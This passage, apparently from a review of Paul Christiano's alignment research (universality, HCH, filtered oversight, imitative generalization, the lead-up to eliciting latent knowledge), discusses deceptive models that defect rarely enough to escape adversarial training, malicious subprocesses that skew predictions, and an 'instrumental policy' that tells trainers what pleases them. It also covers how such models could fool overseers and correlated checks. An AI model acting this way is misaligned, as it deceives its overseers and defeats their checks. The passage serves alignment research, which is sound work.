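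*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a later paper from Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, took up the same weakness. It considers a deceptive model that is very good at recognising when it is in adversarial training. The model will probably still make a mistake now and then, but if its mistakes are rare enough, the adversary will never see one. For example, if the model makes a mistake on one input in a billion and the adversary tries a million inputs at random, the chance of catching it is about 0.1%. The paper proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour instead of waiting for an instance of it. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to distinguish the deceptive model from a harmless one. This approach needs a way to estimate very small probabilities from the model's structure, but it no longer needs an overseer that knows everything the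 model knows.

### Planning with a learned model

In *Universality and model-based RL*, Christiano considered a system that chooses actions by planning. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The unaligned benchmark does this with one learned component to predict what will happen and another to score it. Christiano's safer version would use amplification or HCH to learn both components and leave the planning to an ordinary search procedure. Both the predictions and the scoring could go wrong.

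The predictions could go wrong because a learning system may consider many models of the world, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. One of these models might contain a goal-directed process. That process could predict accurately for a long time so that its model gains weight, then make a false prediction when this would lead the planner to advance the process's goal.

Researchers still dispute how much influence such processes would have. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* discusses this using two imaginary civilisations. Predictoria makes forecasts from a prior, a starting set of weights on possible models, and Adversaria can run vast numbers of simulations of Predictoria. If the malign prior argument is right, the simulations outweigh the real Predictoria in its forecasts, so Predictoria should constantly predict departures from its normal physics.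 Different simulators might push the forecasts in different directions, but Predictoria would have a strong reason to study the pattern rather than assume the pushes cancel out.

Universality suggested two ways to deal with malicious models. One was for HCH to inspect the candidate models and throw out the malicious ones. A model that makes predictions in pursuit of a goal knows what the goal is, so a universal HCH knows it too. This is an easier case than the agent waiting for RSA-2048, because the malicious model already has its goal when HCH inspects it.

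The other option is for HCH to supply the prior. A malicious model has to predict the world well to gain any influence, so it must be relying on some prior of its own. If HCH is universal, it knows whatever makes that prior good and can provide a better one. The malicious model will then predict less accurately, and even a small difference adds up. If HCH's models assign each observation a probability of 0.90 and the malicious model assigns it 0.89, the odds shift against the malicious model by a factor of about 70,000 after 1,000 observations.

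A malicious model that predicts only as well as the others would not lose weight this way, but it would not gain any either. If it starts with 1% of the total weight and still has 1% when it makes its false prediction, it can move the combined forecast by at most one percentage point. That is too little to matter for most decisions, but it could be enough when the planner is weighing a small risk of disaster.

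The scoring is harder to fix. Suppose the best model of the world is a detailed simulation of physics, and the utility function (the component that scores outcomes) is supposed to favour futures in which people are happy. The simulation consists of the positions and velocities of particles. A human body contains several billion billion billion atoms, and nothing in the simulation marks which atoms make up a person or which of their arrangements amount to happiness, so the utility function has to identify the people before it can score their happiness.

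A utility function that measures the wrong thing could do a lot of harm here. If it identifies happy people by the shape of their mouths, its scores may be quite accurate in ordinary situations, since people who smile are often happy. But the planner searches a great many possible futures for the one with the highest score, so even if the simulation predicts each future correctly, the planner could find one where everybody is smiling and miserable.

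Universality is at least necessary for solving this, because the utility function needs any information the model has that bears on how good an outcome is. One might also hope that universality is sufficient, because a simulation that tracks every atom in a person's brain can be said to know whether that person is happy. If so, a universal HCH knows it too and can give the utility function that information in plain English.

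Whether it works depends on what "know" means, which the definition leaves open. *Towards formalizing universality* gives a similar case: an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. Christiano remarked that such a case exposes the vagueness of "reasonable" ascription, and he assumed for the moment that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the simulation. If no reasonable procedure does, an overseer can be universal and still have no idea how Alice and Bob are. If one does, the overseer has to work out facts about people from facts about atoms, and Christiano suggested searching for bridging hypotheses that connect the two levels of description. Shah thought that reporting such encoded beliefs in plain English was far from trivial, and he was not sure it would work.

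Of the four uses, this one is closest to ELK. In both, a model makes good predictions that contain a fact people care about, but there is no obvious way to extract that fact. In 2019 Christiano treated extracting it as something a sufficiently well-informed overseer might handle, while ELK makes it the main problem.

### Trouble inside HCH

These uses rely on a trustworthy overseer, and Christiano's ideal overseer was HCH. But HCH could produce something dangerous even if every human in it means well. If each person in the tree passes questions to ten further copies, a tree with a hundred levels contains about 10¹⁰⁰ people. Some of the messages they send one another will be better than others at getting their recipients to pass on something similar.

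Memetic selection is the spread of ideas according to how readily people copy them. With 10¹⁰⁰ people, it could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, so it might also produce processes that pursue goals. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gave this as one reason for defining universality so broadly. He wanted a universal system to dominate any beliefs that could be attributed to such a process, as well as those of ordinary machine-learning systems.

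A commenter in an online discussion of HCH pointed out that a message persists only if people repair it as well as repeat it, so that someone who receives a slightly altered version tends to pass on something closer to the original. A pattern of flashing lights tuned to brainwash whoever sees it would therefore do badly, since a small error could ruin it. An ideology would probably do better, because a believer can restore the doctrine from a clumsy paraphrase. Restricting each person to short, simple inputs would block the flashing lights but might not keep out the ideology.

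In *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, Christiano proposed that HCH check its own work, using two functions that call each other:

- **Filtered-HCH** answers questions in the same way as HCH, except that the human sends subquestions to further copies of Filtered-HCH. Before it returns an answer, it gives Filter the transcript of how it got there. If Filter objects, it returns a special symbol, ⟂, in place of the answer.
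- **Filter** receives a transcript and uses Filtered-HCH to look for the best argument that something in it is problematic. It then asks Filtered-HCH whether, given this argument, the transcript should count as problematic. It does the whole check three times and goes with the majority.

A human in HCH normally trusts an answer they get from a copy, while Filter treats the copy's work as untrusted evidence. Suppose a chain of messages has led part of the tree to call every story from a certain publisher original. A person who receives only the final "yes" has no reason to doubt it, but Filter can check whether the messages that led to it give any reason to believe it.

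Universality is supposed to make this filtering work. If a malicious process inside HCH tries to corrupt an answer, it "knows" why its attempt might succeed. A Filtered-HCH that is universal with respect to that process also "knows" this, so it can reject the transcript. The checker needs a somewhat larger budget than the original computation, *kn* rather than *n*.

A larger checker also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a computation with budget *n* becomes malicious with probability ε, independently of its input and of any earlier computation. A checker with budget *kn* then fails with probability roughly *k*ε. With ε = 0.0001 and *k* = 10, each check fails with probability 0.001, ten times the failure rate of the original computation. But the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has probability 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million.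 Even if we count every wrong majority as a disaster, the failure rate drops from 100 in a million to about 3 in a million.

The benefit shrinks quickly as *k* grows, because the failure rate of the majority rises with the square of *k*:

| Budget factor *k* | One check fails, per million | Majority fails, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 75 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 298 |

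At this value of ε, the majority fails more often than the original computation once *k* exceeds about 58. Christiano's hope that an overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the system it checks therefore matters for reliability as well as for the amount of computation required.

Shah considered this a significant improvement on Christiano's earlier scheme for reliability amplification, which was meant to make a system more dependable by combining several of its answers. A majority vote works well for a question with only two possible answers, such as "is there a problem?" Voting on long written answers is much harder, since no two may be the same.

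The calculation depends on the checks failing independently, but all three read the same transcript, so some inputs can make them fail together. Suppose one transcript in a thousand fools every check and the rest fool none. Each check still fails with probability 0.001, but the majority now also fails 1,000 times in a million, which is ten times worse than the original computation without any filter. A malicious process would also have some control over the transcript, and the transcripts that serve its purpose best are those that fool all the checks at once.

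Christiano had an argument for this harder case too, but Shah said he found it especially hard to understand and might have got it wrong. As he read it, a malicious process inside HCH has to run on top of well-intentioned humans, so only a small part of the computation can be malicious. A small instance of Filtered-HCH might be able to detect that part yet be too simple for the malicious process to take over, but nobody had shown that any size of tree meets both conditions.

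The filter also had to make up for a weakness in the definition of universality. An overseer that searches for the most convincing argument may find one that is wrong. Universality doesn't rule this out, since it only requires that we trust the overseer's conclusions. Shah believed, though he wasn't sure, that Christiano meant to handle the problem by restricting what each human sees and by filtering the results. But Filter works by searching for the best argument against a transcript and having humans judge it, so a bad argument could mislead those humans too. It also relies on Filtered-HCH being universal, which is part of what the filter was supposed to help achieve.

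Shah declined to give an opinion on the post as a whole because he didn't understand it well enough. He said it would help to have a more concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise on top of HCH even when each human sees only a small set of inputs on which they are secure.

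## Which kinds of reasoning looked hard to match?

All four uses of universality assume that HCH, or a similar overseer, can match whatever another computation knows. In the last part of *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano looked for computations that might be too hard for such an overseer to match. He warned that this part was extremely informal and meant mainly to convey his early thinking.

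He described four cases. In the first three, a search tries programs until it finds one, called *f*, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and *f* then answers new ones. The overseer has to match the whole computation C, which consists of the search and *f* together.

### Why a good record matters

As with the program that labels images, *f*'s record is a reason to trust it even if nobody understands how it works. Suppose the search tries a million programs on 40 yes-or-no questions. A program that guesses at random gets all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts, so the chance that any of a million guessing programs does so is about one in a million. If *f* got all 40 right, luck is a poor explanation. With a trillion programs, one of them probably would succeed by luck. This is one reason it matters that Christiano's image-labelling search covers only simple programs.

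The record also supports some of *f*'s intermediate conclusions. Christiano imagined an image classifier that starts from premises that worked on the training set and makes complex deductions about a scene. If its labels are accurate because of these deductions, an observer has reason to believe the deductions too, and the overseer has to match them.

### Deduction from axioms

In the simplest case, *f* makes a short series of deductions from the facts it receives and some axioms. Christiano's examples of axioms are the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If HCH can see the training data, it can match *f* in three steps:

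1. It follows *f*'s deductions on the past questions and finds that the axioms make the observed answers likely.
2. By Bayes' rule, which says how much to revise a belief in light of evidence, it concludes that the axioms are probably true.
3. It applies the axioms to new questions and reaches the same conclusions as *f*.

Suppose HCH initially gives the axioms odds of 1 to 1,000. With the axioms, *f* predicts with 80% confidence whether Bob is bluffing, and without them it gives each answer 50%. The predictions made with the axioms were right in 40 of 50 past hands. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Together, the 50 hands multiply the odds by about 15,000, so they are now about 15 to 1 in favour of the axioms.

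HCH can then use the axiom about Bob's eyes where nobody can check the answer, such as when Bob says where he was last night. If another axiom played no part in the successful predictions, those predictions don't support it. The observer then has no reason to trust that axiom either, so HCH doesn't have to match what *f* deduces from it.

This case is easy because the axioms are already sentences that a human can read. Christiano noted that a program might also make deductions using concepts that humans don't have. HCH would then need to find out what the concepts mean, which is the difficulty in the next two cases.

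### Alice and Bob as atoms

In the second case, *f* answers a question by simulating a physical situation and observing the result. HCH can test the simulation's laws as it tests the axioms, by working out what they predict and comparing this with the data. If the laws predict the data well, HCH can trust the simulation and use it to work out where the atoms will be.

The extreme version is the atom-by-atom simulation of the room with Alice and Bob. HCH starts with only a list of atoms, so it needs a bridging hypothesis to connect them to the two people. It might hypothesize that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice, and that she is speaking when the atoms in one part of the cluster vibrate in a certain pattern.

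HCH can test a bridging hypothesis by checking whether it explains additional facts about people. If a witness says that Alice opened the window at noon, the cluster should be at the window at noon. HCH can also check the hypothesis against what it already knows about people in general. Alice has one body and can't walk through a table, so a hypothesis that picks out atoms scattered around the room will soon fail.

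Finding the right bridge could take an enormous search, but Christiano hoped it would not be much harder than finding the physical laws. The search selected those laws because they helped answer questions about people, so *f* must already contain part of the link between atoms and people. If the past questions were about whether Alice had left the room, *f* must have some way to get a yes-or-no answer from the positions of atoms.

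That part of the link may not be enough, because a program can learn to tell whether Alice has left without containing any rule for telling whether she is unhappy. Christiano later described a more troublesome version in *My research methodology* (2021), where the program reads its training data off a simulated computer and needs no concept of a person. ARC's report that year discussed the general problem under the name "ontology identification".

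Shah's doubt about plain English applies even if HCH finds a good bridge. As he understood the idealised overseer, its perfect search effortlessly finds the best computation or argument, but the rest of the system still has to put the result into words. For example, people could not learn that Alice is disappointed with Bob just from a rule that identifies her atoms.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano defended toy cases such as a neural network that simulates a room atom by atom. Such a network is unlikely, but he argued that powerful models will probably still take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, because he had seen no alignment scheme whose success depended on complexity.

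### A table without labels

Deduction and physical modelling are both familiar to humans. For his third case, Christiano wanted a method that works well but looks alien. He chose a program that always answers the same kind of question, such as how likely the stock market is to go up today.

The program fills in a square table of numbers and outputs the one in the top left corner. Each row stands for a yes-or-no proposition, and the column with the same number stands for the same proposition. Where a row and a column cross, the table gives the probability that both propositions are true. Where a row crosses its own column, it gives the probability of that single proposition. None of this is written in the program, which contains only the numbers and some rules they must obey:

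- If the context shows that a proposition is true, the probability of it and any second proposition together equals the probability of the second alone.
- If two propositions together imply a third, the probability of the first and second together can't exceed the probability of the first and third together.
- If one multiplies the propositions by any fixed numbers (counting true as 1 and false as 0), adds them up and squares the total, the average result implied by the table can't be negative.

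Many tables obey these rules. The program picks the one with the highest log determinant, a score calculated from the table's numbers. If a table includes one proposition known to be true, its score tends to be higher when the other propositions are uncertain and only weakly correlated. The program therefore favours a table that adds as few assumptions as possible to the rules.

An invented example with three propositions shows what the program does. Row 0 is "the market will go up", row 1 is "today is a trading day", which is known to be true, and row 2 is "the central bank will cut interest rates". The only other information is that a cut always makes the market go up. The table with the highest score is then:

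| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Row 1** | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Row 2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The table gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: the bank cuts rates and the market goes up, the market goes up without a cut, or neither happens. The program outputs 2/3, the probability that the market will go up, but the table also gives a cut a probability of 1/3.

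A real program of this kind would use far more information and many more rows. If it had predicted the market well for years, its number for a rate cut might well be informative too. A universal overseer asked about the central bank would have to take that number into account, even though the program never outputs it or labels it as a forecast about the bank.

### Why an argument for the method isn't enough

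One argument for why this program might work is that a table that obeys the laws of probability and assumes little else is a sensible guess. Christiano chose the example partly because such an argument exists, but he didn't think a universal overseer could rely on it. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the program and might be much harder. A version people could understand might also be much longer than the program, in which case even a debate between perfect debaters would need to be larger.

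He also doubted that every good method has a clear argument in its favour. He thought even the table's success would be largely an empirical fact that no simple theorem would establish. The table was a useful example to him because it is easy to imagine a debate judge who doesn't know the argument for it but still seems to be universal. That judge is in the same position as anyone overseeing a method that has no such argument.

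The overseer therefore has to learn from the program's record. It can easily learn that the program predicts the market well, but it also has to work out what the other rows mean and whether to trust them. This requires another bridging hypothesis, between rows of numbers and propositions about the world.

### The simplicity hope

Christiano's reason for optimism was that the correct bridge might also be part of the simplest explanation. A Bayesian reasoner gives complicated statements a low prior probability, and "This program makes good predictions" is complicated because it includes a description of the whole program. The reasoner therefore has an incentive to look for a simpler explanation of why the program works.

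The correct translation of the rows could help by showing that the constraints on the table follow from things the reasoner already knows, such as the fact that a rate cut makes the market go up. Without the translation, the constraints are a long list of apparently arbitrary conditions on numbers. Christiano hoped, and thought it plausible, that the translation would give a simpler explanation exactly when people would believe, on reflection, that the translated table describes reality.

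The reasoner still has to choose between at least two explanations that use the same translation:

- **Explanation (a)** is that if one takes the constraints implied by the translation and picks the table with the highest score, the translated table makes good predictions.
- **Explanation (b)** is that the real world itself tends to fit tables with higher scores, once one translates the rows into propositions.

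Explanation (a) is about a procedure and its results. Under it, the table's agreement with known facts and its success at prediction are separate, and might go together only by coincidence. Explanation (b) accounts for both with a claim about the world. If the world fits high-scoring tables, a program that searches for them will agree with what people know about the world and predict well. Christiano hoped that this "2-for-1" would make (b) simpler than two separate claims. A reasoner who accepts (b) would believe the table's number for a rate cut, whereas (a) gives much less reason to.

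Both explanations fit the market forecasts equally well, so the forecasts can't settle the choice between them. Suppose that every extra bit needed to write down an explanation halves its prior. A ten-bit difference in length then makes the shorter explanation about 1,000 times more probable at the start, and another decade of good forecasts won't change that. The hope depends on (b) being shorter when it is true, and Christiano gave no general argument that it would be.

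He called the discussion "pretty speculative" and said it was hard to be careful, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to this setting. But it matched his intuitions about how a reasonable Bayesian should behave, which made him much more optimistic that a careful Bayesian could dominate C. He also hoped that if people were unsure whether the table describes reality, the method would leave the reasoner unsure as well.

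In a later discussion of informed oversight, he told a commenter that the simulation and the table were where the definition was still fuzzy. He considered them one of the big research questions about whether ascription universality was possible.

### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu raised a more human example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 mathematical results, often through sudden insights he could not explain. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan gave an answer that solved the whole class of such puzzles, and said it had simply come to him.

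Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In one puzzle, the house numbers on either side of a particular house have the same sum. The answer, house 204 on a street of 288, is easy to check because the numbers from 1 to 203 and from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning in words is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which mathematicians have now proved. But he knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned in the same style, and he doubted that a tree of humans could reproduce the intuition behind the results. If HCH is universal, it has to dominate an AI theorem-prover that works as Ramanujan did.

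Zhu thought HCH would need to replicate the intuition, though he allowed that he might be wrong. Christiano's argument about the table requires less, since HCH can examine the theorem-prover and rely on its track record. Zhu's objection still has force where the theorem-prover's internal workings imply further facts that HCH can't check, because HCH would need a way to find out what those facts are.

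A commenter on Zhu's post thought HCH might succeed by reverse-engineering the theorem-prover, but questioned whether *kn* steps would be enough. If understanding a computation of *n* steps takes *n*² steps, understanding one of a million steps takes a trillion, but a *k* of 10 allows only ten million. The commenter thought the number of steps needed could grow even faster, because HCH might need new theory to understand the program. For the theorem-prover, this might include a good account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

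Another comment suggested reducing the work by having Filtered-HCH reject any computation it couldn't understand within its budget. This would lose whatever the rejected computations could have achieved, the same loss that Christiano had described to 80,000 Hours in the case of the particle accelerator.

### When one process designs another

In Christiano's fourth case, the overseer can't rely on a long track record. People often trust new code after only modest testing, because they have a reason to think it will work. For example, someone who writes an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs approved by a proof checker doesn't need to see a thousand correct theorems before trusting it. A powerful AI agent might similarly start with strategies that worked in training, then use what it has learned to design better ones and adopt them with little or no testing.

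Suppose one process, *f*, designs a new reasoning process, *g*. An observer has no track record for *g* and trusts it only because they trust *f*, which has good reason to expect *g* to work. If the overseer already dominates *f*, it knows those reasons too. Matching *g* is then the original problem again, except that the overseer starts with everything *f* knows as well as what the observer knows. Christiano thought the overseer could probably dominate *g*, unless its approach depended closely on the details of the observer's original beliefs.

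The same step would apply if *g* designed a third process, but the overseer must dominate *f* before the argument can start. If *f* is as opaque as the table, the overseer still needs a bridging hypothesis to learn why *f* expects *g* to work. This fits Christiano's ranking of the dangers, in which he was "tentatively optimistic" about agents that design new agents and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

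The table also illustrates why Christiano's practical overseers would need additional mechanisms. A debater that shares the stock market program's working state can read every number in the table but still has to find out what each row stands for.

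## How did the question change between 2019 and 2021?

In 2019 the stock market table was a hard case for a well-informed overseer, who had to work out what its rows meant. By the end of 2021 Christiano was asking how to train the program that fills in the table to explain the rows itself. He moved from the first problem to the second over several essays and forum posts, starting with one in which he returned to Alice and what she is thinking.

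### What training can't check

Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020) starts with a model that predicts what Alice will say next. The model may predict well because it keeps a detailed picture of her thoughts. Engineers can check its predictions against what Alice goes on to say, but they have no such check for a claim about her thoughts. The model also can't make such a claim, because it only outputs her next words.

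Christiano calls information accessible if it meets either of two conditions:

- Someone can check it, given other accessible information, at least once during training.
- The simplest model that gives some accessible information also gives this information correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day might turn out to predict the next month as well.

Everything else is inaccessible. He distinguished between the balance shown on a bank statement and how much money the customer really has, and between whether an argument convinces people and whether it is correct.

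A commenter objected that the simplest model might give false answers to questions that can't be checked. Christiano replied that a model which says Neptune weighs 100 kilograms has not made Neptune's weight accessible, because an answer does that only if it is real evidence about the weight. He conceded that this requirement was hard to state formally.

With this definition, Christiano no longer had to say which ways of attributing beliefs to a computation are reasonable, which was one of the difficulties of ascription universality. He only had to say which facts engineers can check or get a model to report. The essay still assumes that the model in some sense knows what Alice is thinking, but it does not define that sense formally.

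Inaccessible facts matter because of competition, as in the argument about the unaligned benchmark. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured quantity. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests don't measure maintainability or goodwill. He worried that people who can steer AI systems only by accessible facts would similarly lose to AI systems that plan with everything they know. Those systems would not need access to anything as complicated as human welfare. A goal like "total reward over the next 50 years" might be accessible as an extension of "total reward over the next 50 minutes".

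### Two ways to answer a question

Suppose engineers train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts. They reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible and consistent answers where they can't. Christiano compared two rules the model might learn. Under the first, it uses its picture of Alice to say what she is thinking. Under the second, which he named the instrumental policy and labelled BAD, it instead answers the question "What answer will make the person training me happiest?"

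This is the first of the posts leading to ELK in which the two rival policies appear. ARC's later report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), calls them the direct translator, which translates the model's own picture into human terms, and the human simulator, which says what a human would conclude from the visible evidence.

For example, Alice unwraps a present, smiles and says she loves it, but the model represents her as disappointed. If the engineers ask whether she will thank the giver, both rules give the same answer, and the engineers can check it. If they ask whether she is pleased, the honest rule gives "no" and the instrumental rule gives "yes". The engineers find "yes" more plausible because they saw her smile.

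A weak model would do badly with the instrumental rule, because it couldn't predict what its trainers find believable. Christiano expected a model with human-level understanding to score at least as well with this rule as with honesty. Even if the engineers set up their checks perfectly, the two rules would only tie, and the engineers might have little control over which one the model learned. The instrumental rule could easily be the simpler of the two, because it only has to swap one question for another, while the honest rule needs extra machinery to put Alice's thoughts into words.

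Christiano listed several possible solutions. One was to choose the model that needs the least computation to run. A model that follows the instrumental rule has to work out what is true and then select an answer, while a model that just reported the truth would skip the second step. But engineers who always chose this way would lose the benefits of choosing the simplest model, and their systems might no longer be competitive. Another idea was to require two models that cannot communicate to give the same account, in the hope that the truth is the easiest account to agree on. He thought that particular scheme was unlikely to work.

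### What it meant for amplification

In the same essay, Christiano wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own, because they would eventually run into inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produces.

I infer that this is doubt about universality, because if a tree of humans never produces something that the model knows, the tree's beliefs do not dominate the model's. The essay doesn't put it that way. It calls the gap an "obstruction" and refers to Christiano's older writing on capability amplification. The inference is also weak in one respect, because Christiano's practical overseers of 2019 could look inside the system they were judging, and so might obtain knowledge that a tree of humans would never reach unaided.

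When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic, Christiano said no. He was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he suspected would also be hard for other approaches. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up.

### Where the wrong prior leads

A month later, on 5 July 2020, *Learning the prior* proposed a solution. A neural network in effect has a prior, because many explanations fit its training data and training settles on one of them. That may be the one with the smallest weights or the one that training finds most easily. Neither explanation comes close to what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

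Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised this essay together with *Better priors as a safety problem*, where Christiano argued that a poor prior can be dangerous as well as wasteful. He imagined a clumsy programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. With invented sizes, a program of 100 characters in an ordinary language takes 1,000 in the clumsy one. An interpreter for the ordinary language that would normally take 20 characters takes 200. Writing that interpreter, followed by the original 100-character program, takes only 300 characters in total.

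A prior that favours short programs therefore favours the program with the interpreter. Similarly, a search through neural networks might produce a system that does its own reasoning with a better prior, if that is the easiest way to predict well. Christiano feared that this inner system, like the malicious models he had discussed in 2019, might predict well only to serve some purpose of its own.

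Christiano preferred to give the outer system such a good prior that nothing inside it could do better. His similar 2019 proposal needed a universal HCH that already knew what made a malicious model's prior good. In the 2020 version, a search finds beliefs that predict well, and people judge how plausible those beliefs are.

### Imitative generalization

The method later acquired the name imitative generalization. It searches for the change to human beliefs that lets people predict the data best, then uses the answers that people give under those beliefs. In its simplest form, the change is a few pages of notes, Z, and the method has five steps:

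1. A search proposes some notes.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are, which gives Prior(Z).
3. People assume that the notes are true and say how likely each answer *y* is for a past case *x*. A model *f* learns to imitate these judgements, because the search tries far more notes than people could evaluate.
4. The search looks for the notes with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, Z). The sum covers all past cases, with *y* as the true answer in each.
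5. People use the best notes to answer a random sample of new cases. Another model learns to imitate their answers and deals with the remaining cases.

Suppose people have to label photographs of cormorants and gannets but know nothing about either bird. They have 100 labelled photographs, in which every cormorant happens to be standing on rocks and every gannet is over open sea. The new photographs show both birds in both places. The search compares three options, scored here with invented numbers and logarithms to base 10:

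| Notes | Plausibility | Probability people give the true label of each photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormorants are dark with hooked bills, and gannets are white with black wingtips | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | −5.2 |
| A bird on rocks is a cormorant, and any other bird is a gannet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | −8.2 |
| No notes | About 1 | 0.50 | −30.1 |

The first two sets of notes fit the old photographs equally well, so people have to choose the more plausible set. They think it very unlikely that a bird's name depends on where it is standing, so they choose the first set, and with it they will recognise a cormorant in flight. A network trained directly on the old photographs might instead have learned to look for rocks.

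The prior only partly protects against shortcuts like this. Rocks are easier to see than bills, so people using the second set of notes might give the true label a probability of 0.99. Those notes would then overtake the first set after 168 photographs, despite starting out a thousand times less plausible.

People judge the notes and consider one photograph at a time, so nobody has to take in all the data at once. People also do the risky part, deciding what the old photographs imply about new ones. The networks only imitate human judgements on cases like those in their training sample, a task they are well suited to.

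The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that this doesn't exclude rare disasters. Suppose a model learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers on the N training questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards.

Christiano agreed that something like adversarial training would have to deal with this. But he thought that without his method, adversarial training wouldn't help however well it worked, because people wouldn't know enough to tell good behaviour from bad. He now treated this missing knowledge and the agent that waits for RSA-2048 as separate problems, whereas in 2019 both had been part of the case for universality.

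### When the notes become a network

A few pages of notes can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore let Z grow to the size of a library and used amplification or debate to help people consult it. Two AI systems might debate what to predict if everything in Z were true, citing short passages from it. If Z was too long to write out, another model could supply any word of it on request. Amplification and debate would then be harder to get right than before, because they would have to produce a good prior as well as good answers.

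In July 2020 this made Christiano very hopeful. He had expected to have to rework amplification and debate more heavily, and he now knew of no candidate obstruction to either. But he warned that the approach might be impossible for philosophical reasons, and that the essay was far from a convincing argument that it would work.

In his later replies to comments on *Learning the prior*, he was more doubtful. The notes (Z) have to compete with a trained network's weights, which are already a compressed version of the data, so he expected the notes to be about as large as the weights and to look quite a lot like them. He had moved away from the idea of a second model that puts everything the network knows into words, apparently in part because of obfuscated arguments (long arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate). He now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network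 itself, which seemed to him "really hard" and perhaps only a restatement of the original problem.

This change made the meaning of the notes much more important. In English notes, the word "bill" still means a bird's bill, but a person may be able to predict labels by running a network without knowing which of its numbers represent the bill. Someone with the stock market table is in the same position, with good predictions but no labels on the rows.

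In the same discussion Christiano admitted that he had been vague about how an overseer would use the data, and had relied on "the philosophical assumption that HCH is good". In 2019 he had been trying to find out whether HCH was good enough. A year later he could assume that it was and work on another part of the problem, although he said that aligning HCH would still require working out how it should use the data.

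### Honesty becomes the problem

*My research methodology*, the 2021 post in which Christiano defended toy cases, also set out his worst-case standard, under which he rejects a method if it fails in even one plausible scenario. He had suggested something similar at the end of *Inaccessible Information*, which was to write out a proof that the problem has no solution and then search it for a fatal hole.

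The worst-case standard makes a tie between the two rules much more serious, because the possibility that training picks the instrumental rule is a reason to reject the method until someone shows that it won't. A practical engineer might instead train a model, find that it seems honest, and carry on.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano applied this way of thinking to the obvious approach, which is to train a model on people's answers to questions they are confident about and hope that it will answer harder questions honestly too. The model might instead learn to predict what people would say.

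A commenter on the post gave two reasons why training might favor a model that predicts human answers over one that answers honestly. First, if people make predictable mistakes, a model that copies those mistakes scores better than one that tells the truth. Second, a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and choosing the words a person would use requires a good understanding of how people think. An honest model that has to match human wording therefore needs much of the same knowledge as a model that predicts human answers.

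Another participant, apparently Christiano, agreed that it would take something clever to make honesty the best policy. He suggested that instead of rewarding exact imitation, engineers could train a model to recognise when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and correct the system only in those cases. Christiano and colleagues use a similar phrase in ARC's formal statement of ELK, which requires that a model never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

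### Making honesty pay for itself

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, another of Christiano's 2021 posts, gives the clearest link to the previous year's work. It describes its problem as a special case of the one in *Inaccessible Information*, which was how to obtain any knowledge that training can't check. In the special case, a model is supposed to answer questions honestly but could learn to predict human answers instead.

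Christiano first wanted to remove training's bias toward the simpler rule. Suppose a description of how people answer questions takes 1,000 bits, and the honest rule takes 300 more to translate the model's knowledge into human terms. The model needs the description of people in either case, so the honest rule takes 1,300 bits in total, while predicting human answers takes 1,000.

He proposed to let the translation "pay for itself". Training would look for combinations in which the honest answers match the human answers on the training questions. Once the translation is fixed, this requirement rules out most descriptions of people. If it rules out enough of them, 700 bits may suffice to identify the right description among the rest. The honest rule would then take 300 + 700 = 1,000 bits to specify, the same as its rival.

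A tie still leaves the choice to chance, so the next step was to give honesty an advantage. People would label some questions with a quick process and others with a more elaborate one that catches the quick one's errors. A model that predicts the quick labels would get some of the elaborate ones wrong. It could learn to predict the elaborate labels too, but that would take extra machinery, whereas an honest model could answer both kinds of question the same way.

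The post came with a warning that it was very much work in progress. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by someone who had worked on the ideas with Christiano, identified many problems in the proposal and found ways to patch some of them. The proposal still had some influence on ARC's report. One of the report's training methods penalises a reporter (the component that answers questions) if it would work well with many different predicting models. According to a footnote, this method is very similar in structure to the one in these two posts.

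### Two models of the world

Christiano wrote down the gap between human and machine understanding more formally in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021). He starts with a person whose model of the world contains many possible histories *s*. A function O gives what the person would observe in each history. After making observations ω, an idealised person answers a question *q* as follows:

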